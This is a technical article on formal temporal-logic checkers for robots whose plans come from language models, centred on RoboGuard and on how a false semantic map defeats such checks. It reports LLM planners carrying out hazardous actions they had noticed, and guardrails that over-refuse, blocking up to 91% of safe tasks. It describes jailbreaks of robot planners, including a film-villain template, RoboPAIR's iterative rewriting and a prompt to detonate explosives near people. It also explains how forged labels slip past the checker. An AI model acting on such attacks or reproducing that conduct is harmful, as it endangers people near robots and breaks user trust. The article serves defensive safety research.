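# Formal safety rules for robots whose perception can be deceived

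## How a robot planned by a language model is checked against formal rules

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can plan for a robot. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, the model generates a list of actions from a fixed set (drive there, pick that up, put it down), and the robot carries them out in order. Language models make mistakes, and users can persuade them to produce harmful plans, so many designs add a separate program, called a checker, that compares each plan with safety rules written in a formal language and blocks any plan that breaks one. Because the rules have exact meanings, engineers can prove that every plan the checker approves follows them. The proof applies to the surroundings as the robot has recorded them, because the checker has no other information about them.

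Suppose a student in a chemistry laboratory refills a water bottle with acetone, a flammable solvent, and leaves the old label on. Someone later asks the laboratory's robot to warm the bottle of water. One of the robot's rules forbids putting a flammable container on the hot plate, but the record lists the bottle as water. The checker applies the rule correctly to this false record and approves the plan, and the robot goes ahead. An attacker can produce the same result on purpose with a typographic attack, placing text in view so that the robot's vision model classifies an object by the words instead of its appearance.

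Without a separate checker, a language model may carry out a harmless instruction even when something in the scene makes it dangerous. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tested six current models on eleven laboratory and household tasks of this kind. In one of them, the two stock bottles for a buffer solution turn out to be bleach and hydrochloric acid. When Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, the models chose the harmful action in 14% of episodes. When the same models controlled a simulated arm step by step, the figure was 47%. In 55% of the unsafe episodes under step-by-step control, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted, so ignorance explains only part of the problem. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models (those whose developers publish the parameters), while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. The case for a separate checker is therefore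 much stronger for some planners than for others, though even a few percent is a high rate in a laboratory that handles acids.

### From the camera to the motors

Designs differ, but most have the same parts. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a design that pairs a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, with a checker named RoboGuard.

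The Jackal has a laser scanner and an RGB-D camera, which records colour and distance for each pixel. A detector finds and names objects in the image. Other systems do this with a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as words. In *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) use such models to outline every object an instruction mentions, then project the outlined pixels into a 3D map. They identify misclassification by these models as the main source of error in that part of their system.

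The results go into the semantic map, the robot's stored record of objects, places and their properties, which some papers call a world model or a scene graph. On the Jackal, the map is a network whose nodes are objects and the regions the robot can drive to. A link between two regions represents a drivable path, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

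Robots have other ways to learn properties that the detector does not supply. The Jackal's planner can call a function that drives the robot up to an object and asks a vision-language model about it, and the answer can update the map. In Alt's laboratory tasks, each vessel has a tracking number that the robot can look up in a database to learn the contents. Water and acetone are both clear liquids, so with either method a laboratory robot mostly depends on something a person wrote.

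The language model then receives the instruction, a list of functions it may call and the map as text, and returns a plan in the form of a sequence of calls such as `goto(bench)`. The checker compares the plan with the rules. If the plan breaks one, the system can prompt the model with the reason and request another plan, as Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) do in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. Ravichandran and colleagues instead discard the plan and fall back on the safety rules alone. If the plan passes, the robot's skills, which are ready-made routines for driving, gripping and releasing, turn each call into motion.

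On the Jackal, the planner and the checker receive the text of the map, not the camera image, and a detector's mistake looks like any other entry in that text.

### Rules about sequences of events

Safety rules for robots often concern order and time, such as a ban on some action or a requirement to do something before leaving. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, is a formal language for such rules. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs explain LTL in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) using the floor plan of a building with a kitchen, a lab, an office and a few other rooms.

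The smallest unit is the atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false and cannot be split into simpler ones. Examples are "the robot is in the lab" and "there is a cup on the table", the second of which can change without the robot moving. The labelling assigns to each moment the set of atomic propositions that are true then. The sequence of these sets is called a trace, or a word by Tumova and colleagues. Their robot sets off from its charger in the lab and produces the trace {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi} and so on.

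Any proposition missing from a set counts as false, so a bottle with no hazard entry on the map counts as harmless under a safety rule. A designer can prevent this by requiring a positive entry, such as "known to be non-flammable", before the robot may heat anything.

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with a few operators:

| Formula | Read as | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| `¬a` | not a | a is false |
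| `a ∧ b` | a and b | both are true |
| `a → b` | a implies b | b is true, or a is false |
| `X a` | next a | a is true at the next moment |
| `a U b` | a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every moment before that |
| `F a` | eventually a | a is true now or at some later moment |
| `G a` | always a | a is true now and at every later moment |

The other operators are defined from `¬`, `∧`, `X` and `U`. `F a` abbreviates "true until a", and `G a` abbreviates `¬F¬a`, which means that a does not fail now or at any later moment.

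Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but a robot's plan ends. Checkers can therefore use LTLf, a variant for finite traces that De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013 and that *DeepDFA* (2026) recommends for planning problems with a definite end. The operators keep their meaning, and the one practical difference is that `F a` now requires `a` to become true before the plan ends, so a robot cannot postpone it indefinitely.

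### The laboratory and its three rules

The robot that heated the acetone has wheels and an arm. It works in a laboratory with a bottle store, a bench with a hot plate, a charging dock, and a corridor that joins the other three areas.

*Labference* (2026) lists Coscientist, in which a language model plans and performs chemical experiments, and RoboChemist, in which a vision-language model plans a robot's chemical procedures. In *Chemist Eye* (2025), Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues tested a safety monitor on data from a laboratory with three mobile robots. They warn that a fire near such robots could be more severe because the robots run on flammable lithium batteries. Laser scanners and force sensors are little help with chemical hazards because, according to *PREVENT* (2025), they do not let a moving robot detect vials, contaminated gloves or spills in its path.

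The robot has three rules. In the formulas, c stands for any container on the map and a for any area.

- Rule A, never place a flammable container on the hot plate: `G ¬(on_plate(c) ∧ flammable(c))`
- Rule B, never enter a closed area: `G ¬(at(a) ∧ closed(a))`
- Rule C, if the alarm sounds, eventually be at the dock: `G (alarm → F at(dock))`

Rules A and B each stand for several formulas, one per container or area, joined by "and".

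The formula for Rule B is a little stricter than the English. It forbids being in a closed area, so if someone closes the store while the robot is inside, the robot breaks the rule at once, even though it never entered a closed area. `G ¬(¬at(a) ∧ X(at(a) ∧ closed(a)))` is closer to the English because it forbids being outside an area at one moment and inside it at the next if it is then closed. The simpler formula is adequate for the example, but the difference shows why a person who knows the formal language has to read a formula before a robot relies on it.

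Rule C follows a standard pattern that Tumova and colleagues describe as a request and a response. It sets no deadline, so a robot that tidies the whole store before driving to the dock satisfies it. A designer who wants the robot there within a minute needs a richer language, such as signal temporal logic, which adds time limits. The rule also lets the robot leave the dock while the alarm is still sounding, but it must then return before the plan ends, because `alarm` holds while the robot is elsewhere.

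### How an automaton reads a plan

To apply a rule, the checker first converts the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads the trace one set at a time and changes state according to what each set contains. The trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in a state designated as accepting. Such an automaton exists for every LTLf formula, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) attributes to De Giacomo and Vardi. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows double-exponentially with the size of the formula, but *DeepDFA* notes that it is often quite small in practice. For infinite traces, engineers use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

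In the laboratory example, the automata for rules A, B and C need only two states each. The automaton for rule A starts in the accepting state "intact" and moves permanently to "broken" when it reads a set that contains both `on_plate(c)` and `flammable(c)` for the same container. Rule B works the same way. The automaton for rule C has an accepting state, "clear", and a second state, "owing". It is in "clear" after reading a set that contains `at(dock)`, and in "owing" after reading a set that contains `alarm` without `at(dock)`. Any other set leaves its state unchanged.

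The plan starts with the robot in the store, no area closed, and the alarm silent. The map lists bottle 1 as water, and the instruction is to heat it.

| Step | Action | Propositions that hold according to the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | `at(store)` |
| 1 | pick up bottle 1 | `at(store)`, `holding(bottle 1)` |
| 2 | drive to the corridor | `at(corridor)`, `holding(bottle 1)` |
| 3 | drive to the bench | `at(bench)`, `holding(bottle 1)` |
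| 4 | put bottle 1 on the hot plate | `at(bench)`, `on_plate(bottle 1)` |

Only step 4 could violate Rule A. The set there contains `on_plate(bottle 1)` but not `flammable(bottle 1)`, so the automaton stays in "intact". No set contains a `closed` proposition or `alarm`, so Rule B stays in "intact" and Rule C in "clear". All three automata finish in accepting states, so the checker accepts the plan. If the plan had used bottle 2, which the map lists as acetone, `flammable(bottle 2)` would hold at every step and Rule A would move to "broken" at step 4. If bottle 1 actually contains acetone but the map lists it as water, the table stays the same and the checker still accepts the plan.

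As an example of an unacceptable plan, suppose the alarm is sounding while the robot is at the bench holding bottle 2, and someone has told it to put the bottle away.

| Step | Action | Propositions that hold according to the map | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | `at(bench)`, `holding(bottle 2)`, `alarm` | owing |
| 1 | drive to the corridor | `at(corridor)`, `holding(bottle 2)`, `alarm` | owing |
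| 2 | drive to the store | `at(store)`, `holding(bottle 2)`, `alarm` | owing |
| 3 | put bottle 2 on the shelf | `at(store)`, `alarm` | owing |
| 4 | drive to the corridor | `at(corridor)`, `alarm` | owing |

The hot plate stays empty and the store is open, so Rules A and B hold. The plan stops too early, though, so Rule C ends in "owing" and the checker rejects the plan. Adding a fifth step, driving to the dock, would fix this, but no added step can fix a plan that has broken Rule A or B.

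In Yang and colleagues' test, while the robot is still acting, its trace is valid as long as every state change so far is valid and the automaton can still reach an accepting state. For the robot to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting state. In one of their runs, a robot had delivered a book to a bookshelf and its planner declared the task finished. One constraint required a visit to the television after any such delivery, so the checker did not let the robot stop and the planner had to extend the plan.

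How often the checker reads the labels also matters. If the plan had said "drive to the bench" straight from the store, and the checker had read the labels only at the end of each action, it would have missed a closed corridor on the way. Yang and colleagues track the propositions both at each action and between actions.

The sets in both tables are also predictions, since the robot has not moved when the plan is checked. The checker starts from the current map and works out the later sets from a model of what each skill does. For example, putting a bottle on the plate makes `on_plate` true. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) does this for factory robots, evaluating the propositions after each transition and accepting the plan only if no safety automaton can reach a violation state. Yang and colleagues state that their method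 assumes a perfect model of the skills and perfect truth values for the propositions. The assumption about truth values was easy to meet in their household simulations, because they took the locations and states of objects directly from the simulator. A robot in a real laboratory has to get this information from its cameras and records.

### Where the rules come from

Some checkers enforce fixed rules set by a human designer. In the system of Yang and colleagues, the designer writes constraints in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert verifies the formulas. In simulated tasks with household objects, 100% of runs had no violation with verified formulas, compared with 94% with unverified ones. *SLoSa* (2026) instead uses PDDL3, a planning language that, like LTL, can express constraints on a whole sequence of states.

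Other checkers generate rules from the scene. Ravichandran and colleagues give a second language model general principles such as "do not harm anyone", and it writes LTL formulas for the places and objects on the current map. The user's messages never reach this model. When the map contained no people, their robot had no rule about colliding with them; the system added this rule after the robot discovered a person. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) combines safety rules from experts with rules that a language model proposes after analyzing earlier runs.

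Learned judges are models that look at a scene and a plan and give a verdict without using formal rules. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained one to catch plans whose steps are harmless on their own but dangerous together, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. It judged about 87% of test plans correctly. In *HazardArena* (2026), a general vision-language model used as a judge stopped 83% of unsafe scenes and wrongly refused 14% of safe ones. When it saw the image without the text of the task, it stopped only 24% of the unsafe scenes. Tests like these measure how often a judge errs, but they don't prove that any particular plan is safe.

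## What a safety theorem about a robot's plan proves

Unlike a learned judge, a formal checker can come with a theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues prove one for RoboGuard, their checker for the wheeled Jackal robot. The theorem holds for every plan, including one from a language model that a malicious user has manipulated. But it is only about plans and formulas, and the safety of people near the robot also depends on facts that the proof does not establish.

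### From three principles to a formula

Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's functions and a few rules in ordinary words. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The second language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, turns these rules and the current map into LTL formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model because it never receives the user's messages. They instruct it to work through the rules step by step and to give a reason for every formula.

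The formulas use a restricted vocabulary. Each atomic proposition is one of the robot's functions applied to a place or object on the map. If the map M contains two regions and the set of functions F contains only `goto`, the vocabulary is

AP(M, F) = {`goto(region_1)`, `goto(region_2)`}

A proposition such as `goto(region_1)` is true at the step where the plan calls that function. RoboGuard's vocabulary has no propositions about conditions, such as `closed(a)`, which the rules in the laboratory example also used. A hazard in the room can affect the check only if the second model has turned it into a restriction on some action.

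In one published example, an attacker tells the robot to imagine a simulation of a parallel universe and to set off explosives near people there. The planner agreed. It found three people on the map, two of them in a region called `ground_21`, and proposed driving there. The second model had the map but not the attacker's message, and its formulas included these:

- `G ¬goto(ground_21)`, because a person is there
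- `G ¬inspect(knife_1)`, because a knife is potentially harmful
- `G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))`, because the robot should not block a doorway

Driving to `ground_21` breaks the formula about that region, so RoboGuard rejected the plan.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

RoboGuard joins all the formulas into one, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, with one part for each of the n rules. The algorithm then takes φ_safe and a proposed plan p and works as follows:

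1. Translate p into an LTL formula, φ_proposed, and then into a word w₁w₂…w_T with one symbol for each action.
2. Convert φ_safe into a Büchi automaton and start in its initial state.
3. Read the symbols in order, changing state after each one as the automaton's transition function dictates.
4. If the last state is accepting, return φ_proposed. Otherwise, return φ_safe.

According to Theorem III.2, this procedure "will always provide a safe control plan, as determined by the safety specifications" φ_safe, regardless of p.

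Ravichandran and colleagues prove the theorem by treating their algorithm as a special case of an earlier method by Tumova and others for planning under conflicting specifications, so that the earlier guarantees carry over. There is also a short direct proof. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies φ_safe, because the automaton accepts exactly the words that do. If it ends in any other state, the algorithm returns φ_safe, and whatever the robot then does to satisfy φ_safe is safe by that standard.

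In their published proof, Ravichandran and colleagues call both formulas co-safe, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to establish that each formula holds. In standard LTL, where traces are infinite, `G ¬goto(ground_21)` is not co-safe, because the robot could always go there later. The argument works if the automaton reads finite traces, as in LTLf, which is a reasonable interpretation because a plan is finite.

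The fallback is weaker than the word "plan" suggests, because φ_safe is a formula that many behaviours satisfy, including doing nothing. A robot that calls no functions cannot break a ban on calling one. If it is standing in the doorway when the session begins, it can stay there and still satisfy the doorway formula, which only applies after a call to `goto(doorway_1)`.

The theorem is valuable because it holds regardless of p. Even an attacker who controls every word the planner generates cannot get a plan that breaks φ_safe past the algorithm. Engineers therefore don't need to rely on φ_safe being followed by the planner, the component users can most easily manipulate.

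### Three premises between the plan and the room

To get from the theorem to a claim about the room, three more things have to be true:

- The map premise: the map entries that the formulas depend on match the room.
- The rule premise: given a correct map, the formulas forbid what the designer wanted to forbid.
- The skill premise: each function does in the room what its name suggests, and nothing else that matters for safety.

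The proof covers none of these premises. It takes φ_safe as given, uses the map only as a source of names, and treats the functions as symbols. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the rule premise right after the theorem, writing that safety depends on whether the generated formula matches the designer's own understanding of safety. They acknowledge the map premise when discussing limitations, where they list an accurate world model as a requirement and warn that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures.

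The skill premise can fail without any malfunction. On the Jackal, `goto` takes the most efficient route to a region, and that route may pass through other regions. `map_region` drives to a region to look for new objects, and `inspect` drives to the region connected to the object. Read literally, `G ¬goto(ground_21)` forbids only calls to `goto` with that destination. A plan that calls `map_region(ground_21)` satisfies the formula but still takes the robot to the same two people.

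The doorway formula shows how the rule premise can fail. The reason given in the second model's output was that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula only requires a later step other than `goto(doorway_1)`. Because the propositions record function calls, any other later call satisfies it. The robot could drive to the doorway, call `answer` to send the user a message, and still be blocking the way.

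The same published example may contain a naming error. The formula for the rule about hazardous areas uses `construction_1`, whereas the planner's response and another formula use `construction_area_1`. If this isn't a misprint, the formula bans a place that will never appear in a plan, so it can never block anything. The second model had banned driving to the construction area because a person was standing there, so the mistake would have been harmless in this case.

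If all three premises hold, every plan that the algorithm accepts follows the designer's rules in the room. An accepted plan can therefore break a rule only if at least one premise fails, which gives a simple bound:

P(violation) ≤ P(map premise fails) + P(rule premise fails) + P(skill premise fails)

Each term is the probability of a failure that matters for the plan, and the bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Because of the theorem, the bound needs no fourth term for planner failure, but the theorem gives no information about the size of the other three.

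### Which premises the experiments test

Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often attackers could get the robot to adopt a harmful plan. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including detonating a bomb, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, and wrote ten versions of a request for each. They ran these 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated environment (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 trials per attack. The most effective attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the robot's planner complies.

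| Attack | What the attacker can see | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template that casts the robot as a film villain | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | The planner's responses | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, black-box | RoboGuard's decisions | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, grey-box | Decisions and the map | not applicable | 2.9% |
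| RoboPAIR, grey-box | Decisions, formulas and reasons | not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, white-box | All of these | not applicable | 5.2% |

With 210 trials per attack, 2.3% is about five successes and 5.2% is about eleven, so attacks with more access succeeded only about six more times. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten harmless tasks.

These results mostly test the rule premise. Since the algorithm enforces whatever formulas it has, Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. Some scenes required the second model to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. Another experiment in the office building supports this explanation. RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the second model reasoned step by step before writing formulas, and in 12.8% when it wrote them without reasoning first. The rate rose to 25.7% when Ravichandran and colleagues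 also raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. The theorem held in all three versions, even though the rate of harmful plans varied by a factor of six.

The simulations did not test the premise that the map is accurate. Ravichandran and colleagues took maps that the robot had built and randomly added or removed regions and objects. Each resulting map was itself the simulated environment, so it could not be inaccurate. Even the white-box attacker, which was advised to look for parts of the map that the formulas did not cover, could read the map but not change it.

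The real Jackal built its map from its own sensors as it drove. In those tests, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The map and skill premises must have held well enough in those runs, but nobody tried to make them fail. If the prompts were independent trials, zero successes out of 35 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

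In one robot run, RoboGuard had no rule about people until a person appeared on the map. The attacker had asked the robot to find a person and collide with them, and RoboGuard let it explore. The later rule protected the person only because the detector found them before the robot reached them.

Tests by other groups were less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, the harm occurred in 47.74% of runs on average. With RoboGuard it occurred in 23.85%, although RoboGuard did not intervene in 82.05% of runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that its replanning steered the robot away from harm in other cases. But the harm rate fell by about 24 percentage points, and interventions in 18% of runs cannot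 account for all of that, so either the count of interventions is incomplete or something else contributed. The simulated robot also handles appliances and objects, so the second model must anticipate many more hazards than it would for a robot that only drives and looks. Here too, the attackers could write instructions but not change the environment.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard authorized 39 of 100 unsafe commands in the paper's own benchmark and 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in AI2-THOR. The paper's checker, SafeGate, authorized none in either test. The paper describes RoboGuard's rules as written in advance, which is true of its general principles but not of the formulas it generates for each map, so the comparison may understate what RoboGuard can do with a detailed map. Still,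 both outside tests suggest that the rule premise fails much more often than 2% or 5% of the time when the tasks differ from those RoboGuard's developers chose.

### Rules fixed in advance and rules written from the map

A designer can write the formulas in advance and let perception supply the truth values, or have a model write the formulas from the map, as RoboGuard does. The laboratory's Rule A, which keeps flammable containers off the hot plate, is a fixed rule. If the map lists acetone as water, Rule A allows the robot to put the acetone on the hot plate. Generated rules fail in the same way, because nothing in the map would lead the model to write a rule about a bottle of water.

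A wrong value in a fixed rule is easier to find than a formula that the second model never wrote. An engineer can look up the value of `flammable(bottle 1)` and check which sensor or person supplied it, but for a missing formula there is no such record to check. An object that the detector missed is even harder to find, because it has no name on the map and RoboGuard's vocabulary cannot refer to it.

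Generated rules can also become outdated. The rule `G ¬goto(ground_21)` exists because a person is there, but the formula does not include that reason. If the person walks to another region, the formula keeps the robot out of an empty region until the second model runs again. A fixed rule, such as a ban on being in any region that contains a person, applies to the new region as soon as the map is up to date.

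Fixed rules only cover the hazards that someone thought of, an objection that Obi and colleagues make to checkers with constraints written in advance. Wang and colleagues' results give it some support. AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules to each action, reduced the harm rate only to 35.55%. RoboSafe, which generates its safety checks as the robot works, reduced it to 5.75%, the lowest of the six guardrails.

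RoboSafe achieved this partly by blocking almost everything, including 91% of safe instructions in Wang and colleagues' test. The robot completed only 11.33% of safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports an average success rate of 89% on safe tasks from the same family of household instructions. The set-ups clearly differ, since the unguarded robots in that study also succeeded much more often, about 96% of the time, but this does not seem enough to explain the gap. Anyone who intends to use the system should repeat the measurement on their own tasks.

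LogicGuard, the system of Gokhale and colleagues, handles excessive caution by deleting rules. If the planner runs into the same rule more than a set number of times, the system removes it so that the robot can try something else. This makes sense for efficiency rules, such as the paper's example of a ban on making a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. If a designer applied the same mechanism to safety rules, the guarantee would cover only the rules that remained, and the planner could cause a safety rule to be deleted by running into it repeatedly.

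### What each checker relies on as the state of the world

Checkers also differ in where they get their facts. A few developers avoid the problem of perception by testing in a simulator, which supplies the true state directly. Yang and colleagues tested their checker, Safety Chip, this way. LogicGuard also uses a simulator's data, which it converts into true-or-false propositions.

LIMP, by Quartey and colleagues, builds its map with vision-language models and, unusually, lets a person check two of the premises. LIMP translates the structure of the formula back into English so that the user can check the rule and correct it in conversation. The user can check the map by inspecting a 3D view of the objects LIMP has located, but correcting misclassified objects is outside the scope of the work. LIMP also generates the plan directly from the formula instead of checking a finished plan. This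 correct-by-construction plan depends on the map just as much as a checked one.

In RoboSafe, a vision-language model lists the visible objects in the current image with safety-related properties, such as whether they are sharp, and short pieces of Python code check the next action against this list. RoboSafe attributes its resistance to malicious prompts to reasoning from "objective observations" that the prompt cannot influence. This is true of the prompt, but a person who can place a misleading label in front of the camera can influence the observations.

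SafeGate starts with a description of the scene and a profile of the person the robot is serving. A language model identifies possible hazards, and a fixed set of rules then decides whether to authorize the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. SafeGate is meant to ask when a critical fact is missing, such as when a user wants a bottle taken from the fridge to someone in a bedroom and the description doesn't identify the contents. It asked a question for 28.3% of the ambiguous commands in its benchmark, where a question was the right response. Asking also doesn't protect against false information. If the description lists a bottle of acetone as water, no fact appears to be missing, so SafeGate has no reason to ask.

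*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains small vision-language models on 15,100 pairs of images and actions to judge whether an action would be dangerous in the pictured scene, for example watering a plant that stands above a power strip. It uses neither a map nor formulas, so errors can't persist in a stored map, but the model's judgement of the image takes the map's place. Wang and colleagues found that the system let through 33.07% of unsafe instructions when they gave it only text before planning began, and 64.07% when they added the camera image. They suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the instruction.

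| Checker | Where the rules come from | What it relies on as the state | How a false state could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues | A language model writes formulas from general rules and the map | The text of the semantic map | Detector errors, or false answers when the robot inspects an object |
| LogicGuard, Gokhale and colleagues | Experts, and a language model that reviews earlier runs | Propositions from the simulator's interface | Not in the simulator; on a real robot, through the perception system that replaces the interface |
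| Safety Chip, Yang and colleagues | A designer, with translation by a language model and review by an expert | Truth values that the method assumes to be perfect | As for LogicGuard |
| LIMP, Quartey and colleagues | The user's instruction, with a check by the user | Objects that vision-language models find in camera images | Misclassified objects |
| RoboSafe, *RoboSafe* | A vision-language model, guided by stored examples | A model's list of visible objects, the robot's own state and its recent actions | Missed objects or wrong properties |
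| SafeGate, Obi and colleagues | Hand-checked templates that a language model matches to hazards | A scene description and a user profile, then a snapshot of the scene during execution | False statements in the description |
| EMBGuard, Choi and colleagues | Training examples, with no formal rules | The current camera image | Misjudged images |

In RoboGuard, the second language model never receives the user's messages, but it gets the whole map as text, including any answers that `inspect` has added. Words on a sign could therefore reach it through the map.

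### Is a relative guarantee worth having?

A guarantee that holds only if the map is right is a relative guarantee, and there is a serious objection to it. A checker that verifies a plan against a forged map approves it just as it would with a true one, and nothing alerts the user or the checker to the error. An attacker who knows that RoboGuard stops malicious prompts also has a good reason to leave the prompt alone and change a label. On this view, formal verification mainly produces an illusion of safety, because the theorem is strongest against an attack that a careful opponent would no longer choose.

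The project page for RoboGuard introduces it as a general-purpose guardrail "for ensuring the safety of LLM-enabled robots" and does not mention the map. The qualification about the map appears in the theorem and in the paper's discussion of limitations, which fewer people will read than the project page.

A safety guarantee that depends on the map still stops bad plans when the map is correct, and many bad plans arise that way. In Ravichandran and colleagues' simulations, the map was correct by design, and the planner adopted harmful plans in 92.3% of trials under the RoboPAIR attack. The checker prevented nearly all of them. Because manipulating the planner rarely works when the checker is in place, an attacker usually has to manipulate the map instead. That usually takes some access to the robot's surroundings or software, whereas anyone who can message the robot can send it a prompt.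 The guarantee also helps after an accident, because engineers who have kept the map, the formulas and the plan can rerun the check and look for the premise that failed.

The reply is mostly right, except that a false map can also make a checker block a good plan. If someone puts a construction sign in the laboratory's only corridor, a system like RoboGuard may ban the corridor and prevent the robot from reaching its dock during an alarm, whereas a robot without a checker might have driven through.

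It is still unknown how often forged maps would defeat these checkers in practice. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and listed the integrity of the robot's record of the world among the comparatively underexplored areas. The low success rates for attacks on RoboGuard come from experiments in which the attacker could not alter that record, so they are good evidence about malicious prompts but provide no evidence about false labels.

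Whether the guarantee makes a laboratory safer depends largely on how staff respond to it. If they keep checking the contents of every bottle before the robot heats it, adding a formal checker protects them against a manipulated planner with little downside. If they stop because the robot is "formally verified", they lose the person who might have smelled acetone in a mislabeled bottle, and the proof can't catch the error because it assumes the label is correct.

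## Rules satisfied on the map and rules satisfied in the room

When the laboratory robot heats acetone from a bottle labelled as water, its map never shows a flammable container on the hot plate, but one is actually there. The robot therefore follows Rule A on the map while breaking it in the room, so a safety claim has to specify whether it is about the map or the room.

### Two labellings of one run

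Number the moments of a run from 0 to n. Let T(i) be the set of atomic propositions that are true in the room at moment i, and P(i) the set that holds according to the map. T is the true labelling and P the perceived labelling. Each gives a trace, and the two traces have the same length because they cover the same moments. A rule φ has true satisfaction if the true trace satisfies it, written T ⊨ φ, and perceived satisfaction if P ⊨ φ. This gives four combinations:

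| | Rule holds in the room | Rule broken in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Rule holds on the map | The map lists a bottle of water as water, and the robot heats it. | The map lists a bottle of acetone as water, and the robot heats it. |
| Rule broken on the map | The robot is in the open corridor when its camera mistakes a poster for a closure sign. | Someone closes the store while the robot is inside, and the map records the closure. |

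The acetone case is the dangerous one, because neither the checker nor the robot's log shows any sign of trouble. The misread poster wastes time. The robot seldom carries out a plan that breaks a rule on the map, because the checker rejects it beforehand. For example, if a bottle of water still has an old acetone label, the robot will not heat it.

Because the checker works from predicted labels, its approval leads to perceived satisfaction only if the skills work as modelled and the map doesn't otherwise change during the run. If both conditions hold, the remaining question is when perceived satisfaction implies true satisfaction.

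Some verification work deliberately checks a robot's decisions only against its own record of the world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes checking the choices that a controlling program makes given its beliefs, instead of its behaviour in a detailed model of the environment. The aim is to show that the program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This is a fair test of decision-making, since a program that heats acetone recorded as water has made no bad decision, but it does not protect the person at the bench from the error in the record.

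### The step from a proof to the room

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, formalize what connects a proof to a physical system. They use four ingredients: the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, the model m that engineers analyse, and the material x prepared before deployment, such as training data. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, u = (w, e, m, x). The connection is then an implication:

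(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Ĝ is the model-level guarantee and G is the real-world guarantee. Li and colleagues call them abstract and operational, respectively. In the laboratory, Ĝ could be "every accepted plan satisfies Rule A on the map", and G could be "the robot never puts a flammable container on the hot plate". A is whatever makes G follow from Ĝ.

If A is false, the implication still holds, but nothing follows from it about the room. The robot may heat acetone, or it may do no harm because nobody asks for that bottle. Neither outcome refutes the proof. Only an accepted plan that breaks the rule on the labels the checker read would refute it.

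A useful choice for A would rule out the map errors that can break a rule and tolerate the rest. Assuming that the map matches the room exactly would be sufficient, but a working laboratory will hardly ever satisfy that assumption, so the guarantee would hardly ever apply. The assumption is also stronger than necessary. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that misidentifies another vehicle's colour the whole time and still acts successfully.

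### Which errors can break a rule

Perception can miss a proposition that is true in the room, leaving it off the map, or invent one, putting it on the map when it is false in the room. Which error is dangerous depends on whether the rule puts a "not" in front of the proposition.

The signs are easier to see in negation normal form, where "not" appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. Moving each negation inwards puts any formula in this form. For example, "not (a and b)" becomes "not a, or not b", and "not always a" becomes "eventually not a". *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) notes that the result is at most a constant factor longer than the original. On a finite trace, `X a` ("next a") is false at the last moment because there is no next moment, so its negation must be true there. The rewritten formula therefore uses a "weak next", which is always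 true at the end of the trace.

The one-sided error result can now be stated. Suppose that at every moment of the run

- perception misses no proposition that appears negated in φ, and
- perception invents no proposition that appears unnegated in φ.

Then P ⊨ φ implies T ⊨ φ.

The proof shows by induction on the formula that whenever some part ψ of φ holds at moment i on the perceived trace, ψ also holds at moment i on the true trace.

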